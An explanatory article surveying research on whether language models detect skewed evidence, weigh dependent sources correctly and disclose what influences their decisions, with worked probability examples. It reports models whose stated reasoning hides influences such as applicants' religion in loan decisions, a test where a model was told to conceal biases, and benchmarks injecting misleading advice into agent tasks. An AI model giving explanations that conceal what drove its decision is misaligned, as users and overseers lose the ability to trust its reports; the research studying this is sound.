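On the linked questions, the model was right 6% of the time when it had the first two of the three paragraphs it needed. Its confidence in those cases was 71% before training and 16% afterwards. Before training, its confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, but afterwards it stayed low until the model had the decisive one.

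The results were similar for a newborn with a blocked bowel. Given the medical history and an X-ray, Qwen3.5-9B named the right disease in four of ten attempts. Its confidence was 99% before training and 51% afterwards. Adding a biopsy result that settled the diagnosis raised its success rate to 100% and the trained model's confidence to 97%.

The warning can come from a separate model. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, trained to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates, did so at least as accurately as Kimi did after the same training. A user who has enough questions with known answers could therefore train a separate checker for a system they can't retrain.

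SuffiCE is good evidence that models can learn to notice missing evidence when the question shows what is needed, such as certain tests for a diagnosis or the final step in a chain of reasoning. But nothing in the five favourable trials shows that the company left out five others. Li and colleagues also removed evidence but never falsified it, so a model trained this way might be just as confident when the decisive paragraph is wrong as when it is right.

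### Errors that only outside knowledge can reveal

In May 2024, a search engine's AI told people to add glue to pizza sauce because it had taken a forum joke seriously. A model could have caught the error using what it had learned about food. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) discusses this case and measures how often models use such knowledge.

Researchers gave models questions along with a set of facts from the database Wikidata, and in some versions replaced the answer with a wrong one. On questions that the same model answered correctly without any supplied facts, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8.2% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 12.0%, when given the wrong facts and permission to use its own knowledge.

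The models didn't always repeat the planted error. Llama answered about 20% of these questions wrongly and declined to answer most of the rest. Declining is a crude flag because it protects the user from the error but doesn't show what is wrong with the evidence.

Pham Van and Tran then had each model, before answering, write notes on what it knew about the supplied facts and whether that knowledge confirmed or contradicted them. A small trained network estimated how likely each note was to be true. With these notes, Qwen answered correctly 67.0% of the time and Llama 32.2%. The models had much of the knowledge needed to catch the errors, but seldom used it unless a separate step prompted them to.

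A conflict between the evidence and the model's knowledge doesn't show which one is wrong. One method, AdaCAD, measures how much a document changes the model's probabilities for the next word, and moves the answer further towards the document when the change is large. When Llama was given wrong documents, this measure averaged 0.375 on questions it could answer correctly alone and 0.367 on questions it couldn't, which isn't a meaningful difference. On the questions it could answer alone, Llama gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong documents with AdaCAD, compared with 20% without it.

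The user has to know how reliable each side is on such questions, as when a doctor and a model disagree. Pham Van and Tran let the user set the source's reliability. With the correct setting, their system outperformed the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong evidence they tried. It scored up to 26 points higher, where the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

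In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested whether low confidence is a reasonable warning sign without such help. They used three older models, Fanar1-9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages to contain plausible errors. Each model answered every question 15 times without a passage, with the correct passage and with the false one.

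The false passages often made the models consistently wrong. Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly before it saw the false passage. Its answers were now wrong, but its uncertainty, calculated from the scores it gave to possible next words, stayed low. A probe of the models' internal states detected wrong answers better than these uncertainty measures did.

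Asking for the model's confidence can be even worse. Mason and Anand asked models from four open-weight families about common facts, surprising facts, plausible inventions, obvious inventions and things nobody could know. The models' confidence was highest on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. A right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one only 28% to 36% of the time, depending on the family, which is worse than chance.

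The size of this effect depends on the questions. Many of Mason and Anand's questions invited the models to make things up, and the models were less sure about unknowable things, such as what is in the next room. The effect is also not inevitable, since Finlay and colleagues trained models to state much better probabilities. But false premises are a common kind of skewed input, and the models were most confident about questions that contained them, when they most needed to warn the user.

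The spread of the model's probabilities over possible next words was a better signal, ranking answers correctly about 76% of the time. But it failed on citations because the models produced invented references with more certainty than real ones.

### Skew that the training data share

Outside knowledge can't help a model detect a skewed input if that knowledge is wrong in the same way. When Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B who the US president was, it answered "Joe Biden", which had been true when its training data were collected. If the model flagged articles that contradicted this answer, it would miss an old article naming Biden as president and flag a correct new one.

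Pham Van and Tran found that the benefit of their method disappeared on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The likelihood argument predicts this, because a model without that knowledge assigns equal likelihood to right and wrong facts. With no facts supplied, Qwen answered 45% of the questions wrong and 43% right, so its memory was a poor standard for judging documents.

Selective publication could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If journals rarely publish unfavourable trials of a drug, a model trained on those journals will predict that nearly all trials are favourable, so five favourable trials will look like a normal sample. Asking a second model trained on the same journals wouldn't help much. Evidence of the skew has to come from outside the shared data, such as from a trial register, a dated official record or a new measurement.

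### Influences that the model doesn't mention

Accurate evidence can still affect a decision improperly. For example, a loan applicant's religion is an influence quantity if it changes a model's estimate of whether they will repay. Many models write out their reasoning, so a user might expect to see an improper influence there.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One AI model read a few applications and listed features that might matter. Another wrote two versions of each application that differed in one such feature, and the tested model decided on both. A feature counted as an undisclosed influence if it shifted decisions in one direction by a statistically significant amount and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

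In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one example, it rejected one version of an application, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version.

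Most of the undisclosed effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. They included a preference for formal writing in loan applications and, for one model, for job candidates who spoke Spanish. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic effects favoured minority applicants, so a panel of these models would tend to repeat the bias. The shared direction could partly come from other differences between the paired applications, although the researchers removed 42% of the proposed features to try to prevent this.

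GPT-4.1 mentioned one racial cue in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok therefore had few undisclosed influences, but mentioning an influence doesn't remove it. In some loan decisions, Grok noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, but the background may still have affected the decision.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain features and hide this from its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It can only find an influence that the first AI model proposes, so finding no bias doesn't mean there is none.

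### How to use an imperfect flag

A flag can be useful even if it misses many skewed inputs. Suppose 10% of inputs are skewed, and a model flags 60% of those and 15% of the fair ones. Out of 1,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed | 60 | 40 |
| Fair | 135 | 765 |
| Chance of skew | 31% | 5% |

A flag multiplies the odds of skew by 0.60 / 0.15 = 4, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47. Most flagged inputs are fair, so discarding them all would lose 135 fair inputs to avoid 60 skewed ones. It makes more sense to check flagged inputs than to discard them.

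The chance that a flagged input is skewed depends heavily on how common skew is. It is 4% if only 1% of inputs are skewed and 80% if half are. In the second case, an unflagged input still has a 32% chance of being skewed.

Whether to act on the flag depends on how the cost of checking compares with the cost of relying on a skewed input. Suppose a check costs $10 and always finds the skew, and relying on a skewed input costs $100. Checking all 1,000 inputs costs $10,000, and checking none costs the same in losses. Checking only the flagged inputs costs $5,950, made up of $1,950 for the checks and $4,000 for the 40 skewed inputs that the flag misses. At $10 a check, the flag is worth using if relying on a skewed input costs between about $33 and $200. Above that range it is cheaper to check everything, and below it, to check nothing.

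The average catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of skew. Suppose 60 of the 100 skewed inputs have visible faults, such as old dates, and the model flags 90% of them. The other 40 omit evidence, such as unfavorable trials, without leaving a trace, and the model flags 15% of them, the same rate as for fair inputs. The model still flags 54 + 6 = 60 of the 100 skewed inputs. When it raises no flag, the chance of a visible fault falls from 6% to 0.7%, but the chance of a hidden omission barely changes, from 4% to 4.2%.

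### Testing a flag with planted skews

Users seldom know which of their past inputs were skewed, so they can't measure a flag's performance from ordinary use. They can plant skews instead:

1. Collect inputs that someone has carefully checked, along with the correct answers.
2. Copy each one and introduce a single fault, such as an old figure, a deleted result or a false statement.
3. Give the model the original and the altered version in separate conversations, with the same instructions it will have in real use.
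4. Record whether it raises a flag and whether its answer is right.

A model's catch rate is the share of altered inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of originals it flags. Measuring a catch rate near 60% to within 10 points takes about 92 altered inputs for each kind of skew, and measuring a false-alarm rate near 15% to within 5 points takes about 196 originals. AgentCheck has ten scenarios of each kind, so an agent that passes five of them could have a true pass rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

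A test of whether a model can flag skewed inputs shouldn't let it identify the planted faults by a surface feature. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests AI judges with wrong answers that have an invented citation, a very confident tone or professional formatting, alongside plain correct ones. One wrong answer cites a made-up 2021 paper as evidence that phones die if charged past 100%. If only the wrong answers had citations, a model that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score. The test should therefore also include correct answers with real citations, and facts that have old dates but haven't changed.

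Whether a model flags a faulty input also depends on how persuasive the fault is. *XYEval* (2026) adds misleading advice to computing tasks. An AI model that has seen the correct solution writes up to two sentences recommending a wrong approach, such as editing a particular configuration file. The Gemini models tested wrote their own advice, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote it for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Differences in the results could therefore come from the advice as well as from the models.

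EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports that misleading advice lowered the model's success rate on a Google DeepMind benchmark from 67.4% to 36.0%, and that a warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. A user who plans to rely on such a warning should test the model with the warning in place, and should include good advice in the test to see how much of it the model starts to reject.

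### Why a flag can miss the inputs that cause errors

The knowledge that would let a model flag a false statement would also help it avoid being misled, so flags may be most common where they are least needed. Suppose a model resists 55 of 100 planted skews and flags 48 of those. The other 45 mislead it, and it flags only 12. Its catch rate is 60%, but it warns the user about only 27% of the errors the skews cause. The tester should therefore calculate the catch rate separately for cases in which the altered input changed a right answer into a wrong one.

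The input can also make a model check its work less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models the same problems alone and with irrelevant material, such as passages from Shakespeare or an earlier unrelated problem. The extra material shortened the models' reasoning by up to 74%, and most of the cut came after they had found a first answer, when they would normally check it.

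To rule out differences in the earlier reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues took unfinished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and had the model continue it for 64 tokens (short pieces of text). The model stopped reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt had no irrelevant text, and 46% of the time when it had 16,000 tokens of it. With the irrelevant text, the model also used words like "wait" and "but" less than half as often.

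Shorter reasoning didn't always make the answers much worse. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning on graduate-level science questions shrank by 74%, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a long irrelevant passage lowered accuracy on the same questions from 78.3% to 57.6%. The experiment didn't test whether models flag skewed inputs, but a model that checks its own answers less may also check its evidence less. It could then flag a fault in a single page but miss it when that page is inside a long file, so testers should plant faults in inputs as long and cluttered as the ones people will use.

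## Whether a model discounts repeated and dependent sources

Accurate documents can still mislead a model when several of them come from one source. Suppose a doctor gives a model six articles that support a treatment, and three of them come from the same research team. If those three describe the same patients in different words, the model should count them as one article. If each describes a different group of patients, the model should give them more weight than one article but less than three from separate teams, because a flaw in the team's methods could affect all three.

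### How people handle repeated reports

People often count repeated information more than once, which economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann measured this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) by paying people to estimate unknown numbers. In an example from their 2013 working paper, four computers produce noisy estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw such estimates directly. The other group saw the first computer's 12 and the reports of three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged that 12 with one of the other estimates, giving 10.5, 11 and 6. This group knew how the intermediaries had produced their reports, so they could work out the original four numbers. Somebody who averages the four reports instead gets 9.88, because the first computer's estimate then has 62.5% of the weight rather than 25%.

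Enke and Zimmermann scored the answers on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the estimate of someone who ignores the overlap. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the averaged reports, and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the original estimates. Tripling the stakes hardly changed the median (0.65). In a simpler version of the task the median was 0.00. Many people can therefore correct for an overlap when the problem is simple enough.

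People can also give correlated sources too little weight. In Hossain and Okui (2019), *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, participants received ten forecasts of a company's earnings and full details of how the forecasts' errors arose. They gave too much weight to forecasts whose errors were strongly or moderately correlated, but too little to weakly correlated ones. Hossain and Okui explain both results by combining correlation neglect with a tendency to treat information as more precise than it is. The participants then saw the average prediction of everyone in the session, including their own, but still gave their own prediction an extra weight of 19% to 26%.

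### An exact test for language models

To test whether a model gives dependent reports the right weight, a researcher needs to know that weight. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built cases where they could calculate it. A hidden state is either 0 or 1, and the prompt gives the prior probability that it is 1. Two sources each have their own reading of the state, and each sends three reports of that reading. Any single report is right 65% of the time.

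The dependence is the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same source, and changing it changes where the errors come from. At a dependence of 0, both sources always have the right reading, but each report has an independent 35% chance of being wrong. At a dependence of 1, a source's reading is wrong 35% of the time, and its three reports repeat that reading exactly. Both kinds of error occur at the two levels in between.

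If *a* is the chance that a source's reading is right and *e* the chance that a report garbles it, three agreeing reports from one source multiply the odds of what they say by

[*a*(1 − *e*)³ + (1 − *a*)*e*³] / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)³ + *ae*³]

At a dependence of 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199, so the three reports together multiply the odds by 2.87. One report alone multiplies them by 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86. Since 1.86 to the power of 1.7 is 2.87, the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones.

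| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Factor for the odds | Probability, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 reports | 6.4 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 reports | 2.9 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 reports | 2.2 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.0 report | 1.9 | 65% |

The effective-number formula for averages gives 1.9 and 1.4 effective reports at the middle levels of dependence, which is slightly too high for yes/no reports. At a dependence of 0.6, the second report adds 0.24 of a report and the third adds 0.03. When a source's reports split two to one, together they are worth exactly one report for the majority side at every level of dependence below 1.

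### What counting each source once costs

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. This is right when the later reports are copies, but it discards good evidence when they are independent. Suppose all six reports give the value 1, the prior is 50% and the dependence is 0. The right answer is 98%, but a model that counts each source once will give 78%.

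The error from any such rule can be calculated before querying a model. The table gives the average squared difference between a rule's probability and the exact one, which equals the amount by which the rule raises the Brier score above its best possible value.

| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count every report | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
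| Count each source's majority once | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

Taking the majority of a source's reports works better than taking the earliest, because the earliest is in the minority a third of the time when the reports split two to one. Shao and colleagues tested only the earliest-report rule on models.

They gave 2,976 cases to four models, with and without the instruction. Every prompt stated how the reports arose, how reliable and how dependent they were, and which source each came from. The table shows squared error, measured as before, first without the instruction and then with it.

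| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 → 0.043 | 0.019 → 0.025 | 0.022 → 0.013 | 0.031 → 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 → 0.065 | 0.047 → 0.045 | 0.043 → 0.038 | 0.029 → 0.026 |

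Without the instruction, Opus and Sol gave the exact probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 cases. With it, they followed the rule every time and reproduced its error. At a dependence of 0, this lowered their accuracy in deciding between 0 and 1 by 7 percentage points.

Haiku, which ran without extended reasoning, overcounted at every level of dependence. As dependence rose, it treated three agreeing reports as worth 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent ones. At low dependence, the instruction introduced a larger error than the overcounting it was meant to correct. It helped only at dependence of 0.6 and above, where the rule's own error was smaller than Haiku's.

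Luna, also without reasoning, had the opposite fault and often repeated the prior regardless of the reports. It also almost never followed the instruction. At a dependence of 0, the rule's answer differed from the prior in 415 cases, and Luna gave the rule's answer in one of them. Its error at that level still fell, because the instruction moved its answers in the right direction, but its improvements at the other three levels could be due to chance. Checking whether a model follows an instruction therefore doesn't show whether the instruction helps.

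Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, which told models that copies add nothing and warned against both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any model but helped little. With exact copies, it lowered Haiku's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction.

Opus and Sol's near-perfect scores show that they can do the calculation when given the numbers. But a user with six news articles rarely knows how much the articles depend on one another. In a follow-up on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact figures and described the dependence in words. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when they had the figures. Some loss was unavoidable because the models no longer had the information needed for an exact match. Both still gave agreeing sources less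 weight as dependence rose.

### When the evidence repeats the model's own mistake

A model usually favors an answer before it reads the evidence, so that initial answer acts as another source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects what a model accepts. They recorded the probabilities that open-weight models assigned to various answers to a problem, then gave the models one of those answers as a tool's output or a user's statement. For 4 × 28 + 15, a calculator might report 137 instead of 127.

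All nine models in the arithmetic tests were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if they had already assigned it a relatively high probability. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common mistake 65% of the time, but accepted other wrong answers about as far from the truth only 6% of the time. On most of the problems in this comparison, the models had assigned their most common mistake a higher probability than the correct answer before they received the evidence.

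That pattern alone is not irrational, since anyone should find a plausible claim easier to believe. Kawada and Kellis separate the reasonable part from the rest with a formula for the odds of the suggested answer against the true one:

odds after = (odds before)ʷ × effect of the message

By Bayes' theorem, *w* should be 1. In the nine models it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave too little weight to their prior odds. Suppose a message multiplies the odds of a suggested answer by 100. If the prior odds were 2 to 1, they should rise to 200 to 1, and a model with *w* = 0.4 raises them to 132 to 1. If the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, they should rise only to 1 to 10, and the model should reject the answer. Instead, the same model raises them to 6 to 1 and accepts it. Such a model accepts many implausible errors and nearly all the plausible ones.

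A message's effect should also depend on which mistakes its source tends to make. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time. If 1% of its errors consist of giving a particular answer, a report of that answer should multiply the odds that it is correct by 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.01) = 400. If half of its errors do, the factor is only 8. A tool built on a similar model may well favour the same mistakes as the model that reads its output, so its agreement is weakest as evidence when the reading model is most likely to be persuaded by it.

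Kawada and Kellis also tested repeated messages. Models largely discounted a message identical to an earlier one. When a second message agreed with the first but was presented differently, it added less than it would have alone, and the shortfall was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. Their formula produces this reduction even for independent sources, because *w* shrinks the first message's effect when the second arrives. A user therefore can't infer from the reduction that the model has identified where the messages came from.

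Models can adopt wrong answers even when they are able to detect them. Kawada and Kellis gave 12 models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke at least one condition. When asked to check these solutions with room to reason, 11 of the models rejected at least 90% of them. But when a model had to solve a puzzle and was given a solution it had rejected while checking, it adopted that solution 93% to 100% of the time. Most models wrote very little reasoning when solving problems, even when they had room for it. On science problems, Gemma 4 31B adopted fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, so the results may overstate the problem for models that reason at length by default.

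### Knowing a source's record without using it

Models show a similar gap between recognising which source is more reliable and relying on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios in which sources disagree, for example about where an object is. In one test, one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim it supported. Then they swapped the records.

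Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct. But if the records are the only difference and past accuracy continues, the odds favour the better source by 7 to 1, so switching sides every time gives a model the best chance of being right. The last column comes from another test and shows how much a model's choices changed when the reports traced back to separate original records instead of one shared record.

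| Model | Recognised the better record | Change in choices after the swap | Change with separate origins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |

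All six models could name the more reliable source, but their use of that knowledge ranged from none to complete. A model could use one kind of information well and ignore the other. Where the reports came from changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points in this arrangement, but by 42 points in another, in which two speakers either shared one record or had separate ones. A user who tested it on only one arrangement would have misjudged it on the other.

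The prompt can change how much weight a model gives to a source's record. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts after the original text raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source added little. Adding a rule for weighing evidence then raised the effect to 64 and 65 points, respectively. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, none of these changes raised the effect above 1 point, but the rule raised the effect of sources having separate origins from 36 to 58 points.

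### Testing an instruction before relying on it

These studies suggest a procedure for someone who regularly gives a model several documents about one question:

1. Trace each document to the original observation behind it. State in the prompt which documents share an origin and, if known, how reliable each source has been.
2. Remove exact copies and rewordings. Keep documents from the same source that contain new observations.
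3. Collect past cases with known answers. Have the model give a probability for each case twice, in separate conversations, once with the count-once instruction and once without it.
4. Compare the two Brier scores, and use the instruction only where it clearly lowers the score.

The first step can take some work, because articles often don't name their source. It is worth doing because a model can't discount an overlap unless the prompt or its own knowledge reveals it. But stating the overlap may not be enough. Shao and colleagues cite a study of medical fact-checking in which models gave too much credit to several papers from one trial even though they could recognise that the papers were related.

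The comparison in step 4 needs separate results for different degrees of dependence. If a test set contained equal numbers of cases from the four levels in the double-counting study, the instruction would lower Haiku's average error by only 0.001, even though it would raise the error by 0.030 with independent reports and lower it by 0.030 with copies. A user who can't measure dependence can at least separate cases where the documents reword one announcement from cases where they add new observations.

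If the difference between the two squared errors varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 54 cases are enough to estimate its average to within 0.04, which is precise enough to detect the harm to Opus and Sol when the reports are independent. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 860 cases.

The test should use the same prompt and answer format as the real work. When Shao and colleagues told Haiku to answer without showing its reasoning, its exactly right answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Part of the drop could have come from running the test at a later date.

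Users can test other instructions the same way. A good candidate is to take the majority of each source's reports as that source's vote, which works better than using the earliest report when the reports aren't copies. It is also harder to manipulate, because under the earliest-report rule anyone who controls which report arrives first controls that source's whole vote.
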